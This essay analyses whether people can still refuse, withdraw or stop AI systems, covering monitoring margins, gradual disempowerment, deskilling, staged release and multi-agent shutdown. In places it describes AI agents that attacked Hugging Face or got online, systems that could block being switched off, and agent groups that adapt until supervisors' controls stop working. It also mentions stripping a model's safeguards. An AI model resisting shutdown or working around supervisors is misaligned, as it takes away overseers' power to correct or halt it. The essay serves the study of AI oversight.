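The proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress so that monitors can keep up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems improve by 14 points a year on some scale, while the level that monitors can handle rises by 10. An 8-point margin would then disappear in two years. Capping progress at 10 points a year would preserve the margin, and faster progress in monitoring would let people raise the cap. But Barak still has no good way to set the cap, and no such scale exists for monitoring.

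On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

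Companies could use perplexity as a common measure, and OpenAI has already published its own figures. But a model's skill at predicting text is only loosely related to how easily people can monitor it. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how long they can work alone or how well they can hide what they are doing. Perplexity could show how fast models are advancing, but people would still need separate tests of whether the monitors were keeping pace.

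Anthropic has started with a smaller limit that it can apply alone. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quoted Amodei as explaining that even this short delay prevents the tightest loop of self-improvement and gives researchers time to study the new model. Amodei had also discussed a delay of more than 60 days. After the 14 days, Anthropic can use the model for this research and decides how much of the work people still direct.

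## Whether dependence removes the choice first

A conditional handover assumes that people can still set conditions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose that ability even if every AI system does what its users ask. It argues that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these institutions have always needed people in order to function. If AI takes over the work, society could reach the soft point of no return before any system resists being switched off.

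### What institutions need people for

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed steady for over a century. People earn money by doing useful work and spend it on what they want, so companies profit by supplying it. Consumers get their coffee even though hardly anyone who supplies it, from farmer to barista, works out of concern for them. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Strikes also stop working, because an employer that can run on AI doesn't need to settle.

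Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would keep replacing people with AI. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. People also stop training for an occupation when they expect AI to take it over, so employers find fewer people to hire and turn to AI sooner.

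Wages might give no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. A government that used wages to decide when to act would see them rising until quite late.

Speed would add to the pressure. Like Ball, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks companies run by AI could outpace those run by people. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he pointed out that AI systems are easier to manage because they don't need the same motivation or pay as people. He thinks the same might be true of armies and governments, even if developers had solved alignment.

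Schulman proposed a "leash" that would require an AI system to get a person's approval before doing anything consequential, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The AI might therefore have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

An invented example shows how much this could slow a company down. Suppose a negotiation takes 40 decisions, each depending on the last, and an AI system needs a minute for each. Working alone, it finishes in 40 minutes. If a person must approve each decision and needs half an hour to understand it, the negotiation takes nearly 21 hours. Hiring more people doesn't help, because nobody can approve a decision that the AI hasn't reached yet. Competition would give the company a reason to save time by counting fewer decisions as consequential.

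Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed. He expected a lot of pressure to drop the leash because it slows things down. He was more worried that regulators would use the leash to keep AI out of jobs it ought to do. He compared this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

The argument about culture is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from person to person. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with their communities, which has limited how destructive a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, an idea could spread without benefiting its human followers. AI companions also offer more patience and affection than most people can. As more of social life runs through AI, anyone who abstains from using AI gives up more of their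 social life.

Their example of an idea that AI helps spread is "Sydney", the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users' posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. The case shows that AI can help preserve a pattern of behaviour, but people spread this one because they found it fascinating.

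States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, and they can demand a say in return. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep them reasonably loyal. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or similar income and depends less on its citizens. AI could also replace many soldiers and police officers, and help a government stop protests before they grow.

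The comparison has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Voting can therefore protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least while other citizens still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that needs almost nobody. History has no clear example of one, so their forecast is hard to support or refute.

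### How one loss speeds up the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can damage each other. A healthy institution might still correct a failing one, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier.

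A remedy for one problem can also cause another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can again buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them. If it later restricted elections, they would have no work to withhold and little tax to refuse. The government could also regulate AI-made media to protect public debate, but that would give it more control over what citizens hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues think voters could be given more power over the state, but then any influence AI had on public opinion would affect the state more.

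Dependence on AI could remove people's power to refuse without any plot by AI systems, but only if AI replaces people almost everywhere. If companies still need people for some essential task, those people keep a lot of bargaining power, as dockworkers have today. Workers whom AI has already replaced also keep some power if they could take the work back, which depends on whether they still know how to do it.

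### A model of lost skill

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to work out when people would lose that knowledge. Their model tracks human skill (H) and the share of tasks people delegate to AI (D), both between 0 and 1, and holds the AI's ability (K) fixed.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives the rate at which skill changes. People learn at a speed set by α, but only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. A small constant, ε, lets them learn a little even when they have no skill. They forget at a speed set by β, and faster the more they delegate. The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H), and γ sets how strongly they respond to that gap. They also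 copy each other, with a strength set by δ.

Lost skill returns slowly because beginners learn slowly. Suppose α and β are both 0.05, ε is 0.01, and people delegate everything. Their skill falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 44 units of time. If the AI then disappears and they do all the work themselves, they need about 85 units to get back to 0.9.

Park and colleagues claim much more than this. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, and that going from no skill to 0.5 would take about 2,000 units of time, but their equation gives about 92. The 2,000 figure is 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning at a beginner's pace. Elsewhere, they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. The equations therefore support a slow recovery once people stop using AI, but not one that takes centuries. The loss lasts if people keep delegating, which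 they have good reason to do while the AI is available and better than they are.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything, depending on where they start. To look for a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps with random variation. When K was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and about 0.05 when K was 0.95. They put the threshold at a K of roughly 0.85, or lower if AI can do a wider range of tasks. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the whole predator-prey system.

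Reliable AI makes the loss worse, because people practise only when they can't use it. When K is 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Even in the second case, people lose most of their skill.

Only part of this rests on data. Park and colleagues used studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots to estimate how fast people forget. But they had just one measured decline for each group, and almost any curve can fit a single point. They also fitted the first equation to 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close (R² = 0.946), but other causes could explain the falling scores, and nearly all the data predate the wide use of chatbots.

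The threshold depends on how the two equations interact, and nobody has tested the second one in this way. In that equation, copying other people can only increase delegation, which leaves out workplaces where colleagues disapprove of AI. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is slightly better than them. More skilled people might hold out longer. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact.

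Measuring K is also difficult. Park and colleagues estimate it by dividing an AI model's score on four professional and academic tests by an expert's score. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. But a test score can greatly overstate how much of a job AI can do. GPT-4 matched experts on medical licensing questions, yet doctors didn't hand most of their work to it. Park and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

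### Evidence from doctors, programmers and pilots

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is still the best-known field evidence. It reported a fall in detection rates among Polish endoscopists, who averaged almost 28 years of experience. These doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study measured their unaided work during a period of regular AI use.

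The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the decline.

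A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
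| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If the two measures are comparable, the experienced doctors' results are statistically compatible with some loss, but not with a lasting one as large as the Polish decline. However, these doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The loss might be larger among doctors who benefit more from the software.

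Experiments can separate the effect of AI from the effect of a busy clinic, but most have been short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and randomly assigned some of them an assistant that already had the answers. They then took the assistant away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, and those who hadn't solved 74%. But the way the researchers excluded participants may have left weaker ones in the AI group. When they fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap was smaller, with 71% solved by the AI group and 77% by the others.

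In the second experiment, 61% of the people given AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so less motivated people may have asked for answers more often. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes, so the lower score more likely reflects missed practice than a lost skill.

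*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best experiment on programmers, which tested how well they learned something new. Software engineers used a programming library they didn't know, with or without AI. According to Anthropic, the engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and they didn't do the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People who supervise AIs that write code need that skill, and some of these engineers would have been slow to acquire it.

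METR (2026) found more direct evidence about refusal while trying to measure something else. It paid experienced developers to submit tasks from their own projects, and chose at random which ones they could do with AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

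These developers could still program without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, but they could choose their own tasks, and many still found working without AI too unpleasant or too slow. An earlier METR study had found that AI made developers about 19% slower in early 2025. Within about a year, some of them were unwilling to work without it for a few hours, even for pay.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact. Werfelman (2015) reports that the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Like the engineers who struggled to find errors, they were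 weaker at the skills people need when a machine goes wrong.

The overview *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the field evidence for lost skill thin and contested, and says that people and AI together are often more capable than people were before. Even if both points are right, refusing AI may still become harder, because a team that works better with AI loses more when it stops using the technology.

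### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can also find an AI system hard to give up because they like it, as with GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users protested immediately, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some had built their work around the older model. Others thought of it as a friend or partner and found its replacement cold. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week.

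Altman had said that OpenAI would watch how much people used the older model before deciding how long to keep it. In January 2026, the company announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite another round of protests.

The first withdrawal of GPT-4o supports the claim that an AI system's usefulness and people's affection for it can overturn a decision to refuse it, even if the system does not resist. GPT-4o did not resist, but its users got OpenAI to reverse the withdrawal within days and kept the model available for another six months. Many of them had become attached to it in little more than a year.

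The final retirement of GPT-4o counts against the claim. OpenAI put the model behind a paywall, offered newer ones and waited until few people were using it. By then OpenAI could ignore the protests, although the remaining 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were probably still hundreds of thousands of people. Those users couldn't keep a copy because the model was closed.

OpenAI was also replacing one product with another, much as the Pentagon replaced Claude. Most users lost a familiar personality but could still get help with their work. If a government had ordered every chatbot to shut down that week, far more people would have had a reason to object, including companies with no attachment to any particular model.

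### Whether people can go back

Societies have given up technologies that once seemed just as entrenched. Leaded petrol was a standard fuel for much of the twentieth century, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The phase-out took about half a century, even though refiners could make petrol without lead and people could keep driving.

Japan's experience with nuclear power is a harder test. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, reactors supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. By May 2012 all of them were off. Power companies burned more gas, oil and coal, and their customers used less electricity. This was expensive, but Japan could do it because it still had other power stations and people who knew how to run them. Japan later restarted some of its reactors, so it was able to refuse the technology for a time without giving it up permanently.

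An economy that ran on AI would need something similar to fall back on, including enough people who could do the essential work. Regular practice could help preserve their skills. In Park and colleagues' simulations with K at 0.9, average skill ends at 0.159 without a practice rule and at 0.305 if people have to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but easy to misread, because these people still have less than a third of full skill. Doing two-fifths of tasks without AI raises average skill only to 0.528.

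Those numbers depend on the untested parts of the model, and real people may do better. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think that particular skills can decay but that basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient, partly because even deliberate training hardly changes them. If so, people who have lost a skill could still learn it again. How people use AI also matters. Park and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it, while students whose AI tutor gave only hints avoided the decline. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on how they use an AI assistant can lead them to hand less of their thinking to it.

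Practicing one day a week without AI reduces a worker's weekly output by less than 20%, however productive AI makes them. The loss is about 13% if AI makes them three times as productive, and 19% if it makes them 20 times as productive. But a company that accepts this loss alone falls behind its rivals, so it will probably want a rule that applies to them too.

Even in aviation, where the US regulator has recommended more manual flying, airlines don't always make practice easy. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that restrictive company policies and the fear that flight-monitoring software will flag their mistakes discourage pilots from flying by hand. Practice on easy flights may also preserve the wrong skills, since the pilots in the simulator could still handle the aircraft but had trouble keeping track of where it was.

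Practice would do less to prevent the loss of bargaining power that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A worker who stays skilled through a weekly day of practice can take over if society decides to switch AI off. But if the employer doesn't need that worker on the other four days, a strike or a threat to leave still has little force. Practice keeps refusal possible, but people would still need votes, laws or ownership to enforce a refusal.

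## What staged release can and cannot take back

Regular practice helps people give up an AI system they already rely on. Developers and regulators use staged release to find problems earlier, while the system has few users. They give a limited group access, test how the system performs, and apply a decision rule to the results. If the system passes, more people get access, or it works with less supervision. If it fails, they need a way to reverse the release.

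### Utah's acne pilot

Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor writing them. It can prescribe only eight creams, gels and similar treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported that this last sample is weekly, but the state's own account agrees with HealthDay that it is monthly.

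That account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, sets out the decision rule. Before a company can apply to leave the first stage, its AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end a pilot at any time, for any reason.

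Going back would be easy here because Utah still has doctors who treat acne, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The office picks cases like this because it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Acne is a sensible place to start, but a good result there is weak evidence about riskier medicine.

### What a developer can withdraw

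Anthropic staged the release of a much more dangerous system, Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the model in early April 2026 and restricted it to about 50 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the purpose was to give the people who defend critical software a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

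On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that its safeguards were meant to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards and fewer users. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, although the order gave no details (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)).

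Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reported that the company had only hours to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

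So a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, whereas the Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using one. But Fable had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked. Even so, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies that had built Fable into their systems might face interruptions. If Fable had been public for three years, the same order would have disrupted far more of them. The withdrawal also cut off Americans whom the order didn't cover, and the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos.

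What a developer can take back depends on who has had the model.

| Who has used the model | What the developer can withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Their access | Code the model wrote, and later models it helped to build |
| Selected partners | Their access | What they learned, including flaws in other people's software |
| The public, through the developer's servers | Their access | New habits, and other models trained on its answers |
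| Anyone who downloaded the weights | Future versions | Every saved copy |

A model's abilities can leak through its answers even if nobody steals the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and replicate their abilities. Closing the accounts doesn't remove the copied abilities. Researchers can't take back a training method once they have published it, either. Some programmers turned down METR's study because they disliked working without AI, which suggests that habits can be just as persistent.

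### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. American companies large and small are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised the warning that removing these models will take several years and cost taxpayers billions if they become entrenched.

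That estimate comes from an older case. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, years after a House committee warned about it in 2012. For AI models, the foreword of the new report says only that replacement "can take months of work", which fits the Pentagon's experience with Claude. The longer estimate could still be right for the whole economy, because people can adapt and rename a model and then build it into other products, so a company may not know that it is using the model.

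Open weights also give the user some protection. Nobody else can switch off a copy on a company's own computers, the way Anthropic had to switch off Fable. The committees warn that Chinese developers are starting to charge some large users and that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its best models, but neither change would delete the copies companies already have. These copies also leave a government with less power to stop others from using the model.

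For a dangerous ability, the second effect matters more. In September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos could. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

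Anthropic's restricted stage gave defenders about five months. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the news about Zhipu's model came about three months later. The head start was useful, but Anthropic also noted in June that people were now finding flaws faster than they could check and repair them. Any flaw still unrepaired in September was exposed to attackers whom no company could cut off.

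### When a pilot is worth running

A pilot, or small trial, costs money and delays the benefits of full adoption. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, uses a mathematical model to find when a company should run one anyway. The company can adopt AI now, run a pilot, or wait. It earns A × k × m in each period, where A is how much the task matters, k is the company's skill at using AI, and m is how good the available AI is. Full adoption costs I, which the company can't get back.

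A company that adopts now starts earning at once, but its system may be hard to upgrade, so it captures only part of later progress in AI. A company that waits sees how good AI becomes and then adopts it only if that is profitable. The pilot costs p and earns nothing, but it raises the company's skill by ℓ before it makes the same decision. A pilot is at least as good as waiting when

p ≤ δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(AkM − I, 0)]

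M is how good AI turns out to be in the next period, E is the expected value, and δ discounts later earnings. The right-hand side is what the extra skill adds to the later decision. If a pilot impresses managers but the company learns nothing it can use later, the right-hand side is zero and the pilot isn't worth any cost.

In one of Tewari's invented examples, k is 0.8 and full adoption costs 2. The pilot costs 0.12 and raises k to 1.2. AI quality is 1 today and averages 1.8 in the next period.

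| Share of later progress an early system captures | Adopt now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

With these numbers, the pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than about 0.22, and better than adopting now unless the early system captures more than about 48% of later progress. Skipping the pilot can therefore make sense when the system is easy to upgrade. Faster progress in AI can strengthen the case for a pilot, because a system that is hard to upgrade then goes out of date sooner.

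Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, counts only the company's profit and assumes that it can drop a pilot at no further cost. As in the earlier worked example, much depends on whether withdrawal works. Suppose the pilot has a chance f of doing irreversible harm worth L to other people. Its advantage over waiting is 0.103, so it is worthwhile for society only if f × L is less than 0.103. If L is 10, five times the cost of full adoption, f must be about 1% or less.

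The pilot also makes the company much more likely to adopt AI fully, though it can still refuse. In this example, full adoption without a pilot is profitable only if the quality of AI reaches 2.5, which has about a 5% chance. With the pilot, a quality of 1.67 is enough, and the chance is about 57%. Making adoption more likely is the purpose of a pilot in Tewari's model, but it becomes a problem if the company's profit and the public's interest diverge.

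### Harms that a small trial misses

Suppose a prescribing AI seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one case is under 10% among the first 100 patients and about 39% among the first 500. In most trials of this size, therefore, no case would appear before supervision dropped to a monthly sample. Utah requires physicians to review every reported adverse event, but this helps only if someone connects the harm to the prescription.

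Some harms don't appear in any single patient's record, so reviewing more of the prescriptions written by Nolla's AI would not reveal them. The AI can prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic, and wide use of an antibiotic can make bacteria resistant to it. If easy prescriptions added to resistance, the effect would build up over years and across the whole population. Doctors who stop treating routine acne may also slowly get worse at recognising unusual cases.

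Early users can also be very different from later ones. The first Mythos users were organisations Anthropic chose because they defended important software, and they had little reason to misuse the model. Their experience showed how useful it was to defenders, but gave very little evidence of whether safeguards would hold once the public could attack them. Fable's safeguards came into question within three days of release.

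Large groups of AI agents pose a similar difficulty. Testing only one or two of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have shown nothing unusual.

### Stages that open too easily

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the Nolla pilot as moving forward "on evidence, not on schedule", so an AI that misses its benchmark stays at its current stage. News reports describe the pilot mostly by the number of patients, which makes it sound as if supervision will loosen automatically after the hundredth. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also expects companies to publish the dates when they change stage and the results that justified each change. Outsiders could then check whether evidence decided those changes.

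An earlier pilot shows how a rule can be too weak. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. Originally, the AI could move to the next stage after physicians had checked 250 prescriptions in total. Becker's reported that nearly 200 drugs were permitted, so physicians might have checked little more than one prescription per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the list.

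Outside criticism probably contributed to these changes. On 20 April, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot. After about three months it had recorded no serious safety incidents, and physicians were still approving every renewal. But the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Nolla later met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

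Even a strict numerical rule lets some bad systems through. For Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over 250 requests, and then more than 99% over the next 1,000. An AI that would agree with physicians 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first test. It would have almost no chance of passing the second, but during that test it would already be sending prescriptions before a physician had seen them.

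Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise when the AI improves or when tired reviewers stop challenging its decisions. Utah reduces this risk for new prescriptions by requiring two physicians to review each one independently in the first stage. It also asks companies to compare how often physicians disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other.

Anthropic's move from Mythos to Fable is harder to judge because the company hadn't published a numerical test for general release. On 2 June it wrote that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards, and on 9 June it released a model with safeguards. The work may have been nearly finished when it wrote the first statement, or Anthropic may have lowered its standard because it expected rivals to release similar models soon. A published test would have let outsiders tell which explanation was right.

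### Use inside the laboratory

Staged release usually starts when a model leaves the laboratory, but its developer may already have been using it for weeks or months. In that time the model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the developer later decides the model is unsafe and never releases it, any successor it helped train still exists. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research only delays this problem.

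Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers would need to treat their own staff as the first limited group, test the model before giving it access to important computers, and give somebody outside the project the power to order a halt.

Governments can restrict a model at this stage if they know it exists. The June order covered foreign nationals who worked at Anthropic, so it restricted use within the company as well as sales to customers. But officials acted after Fable's public launch had drawn attention to it. Restricting a model they had never heard of would be much harder, which is one reason to place independent evaluators inside the companies.

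### Steps that add up

When Utah approved Doctronic's pilot, it specified that the AI would not issue new prescriptions. Nine months after Doctronic's AI started work, Nolla's AI began issuing new prescriptions. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said he hoped to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and that the company was exploring birth control. Each of these steps might be reasonable, but if a legislature had been asked in 2025 whether AI should prescribe hormones to teenagers on its own, it might well have refused.

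In a letter to the state, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raised a related objection, warning that several of these designs change physician review from continuous to occasional. The state can answer that it approves each stage separately and that no pilot can last more than three years without a change in the law. But three years is long enough for patients to get used to the service and for clinics to hire fewer people.

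The risk can grow a lot even if every step passes a sensible test. Suppose a regulator approves any change that raises the risk by no more than a tenth of its current level. After ten changes, the risk could be about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each new step with the original arrangement as well as with the previous step. It could also test whether people can still go back, for example by having a clinic work without the AI for a week before each new stage.

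This remedy requires someone in charge of the whole sequence. Utah has such an office, but nobody does that job for the Chinese open-weight models spreading through American companies. Each company chose a cheap model that worked, and none had to consider how hard the models would be to remove once thousands of others had done the same. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A company that wanted to refuse a model would then at least know whether it was using it.

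## Whether advanced systems could still be stopped

A company that knows a model is inside its products can refuse it only if somebody can still switch it off. Society reaches the hard point of no return once AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. A system might guard its own power supply, but control could also fail less visibly. Stop commands might still go through after agents had found other ways to do what people were trying to stop.

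### One model and many agents

Anyone with access to a single server can end a program running on it, but large models don't run on a single server. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that they run across data centres around the world, which engineers build to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of those data centres. This redundancy keeps a service running when a machine breaks, but it also makes the service harder to stop on purpose.

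Agents are also harder to stop because they can pass work to each other. Suppose a stop command has a 99.9% chance of working on each agent, independently of the others. With 1,200 agents, the chance that it stops them all is only about 30%. One agent left running may not matter if the agents work separately, but if it can restart the others or pass what it has learned to new ones, staff have to begin again.

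*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI systems that don't outperform people at everything can still be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

### When the old switches stop working

Han and Boyle define reversibility for a group of cooperating agents. A supervisor wants to prevent some effect without ending the group's useful work. For each action J that the supervisor may take, Risk(J) is the worst-case chance that the effect still happens within a fixed period, allowing for the agents' efforts to adapt and make repairs. Service(J) is the amount of useful work the agents still do. With a risk ceiling ε and a service floor u, the actions that meet both conditions form the set

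F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

The group stays reversible while F contains at least one action. Growth can remove some of the actions, provided another is always available.

Han and Boyle illustrate this with a delivery business in which different agents plan routes, check them, send out vehicles, and repair broken communication links. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Then the checkers start saving routes they have approved, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. Deliveries get faster, but the next time the supervisor tries to close a region, vehicles keep entering it on saved routes.

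Suppose the supervisor wants at most a 1% chance that a vehicle enters the closed region and at least 80% of normal service elsewhere (both figures are invented).

| Action | Risk before growth | Service before | Risk after growth | Service after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold new routes | 0.5% | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| Cut a communication link | 0.8% | 85% | 20% | 86% |
| Do both | 0.1% | 82% | 12% | 84% |
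| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the agents improve, three of the four actions are good enough. After they improve, none of them is, although the supervisor can still carry out all four. The supervisor would not see this change in ordinary performance figures, because service has improved and no agent has exceeded its permissions.

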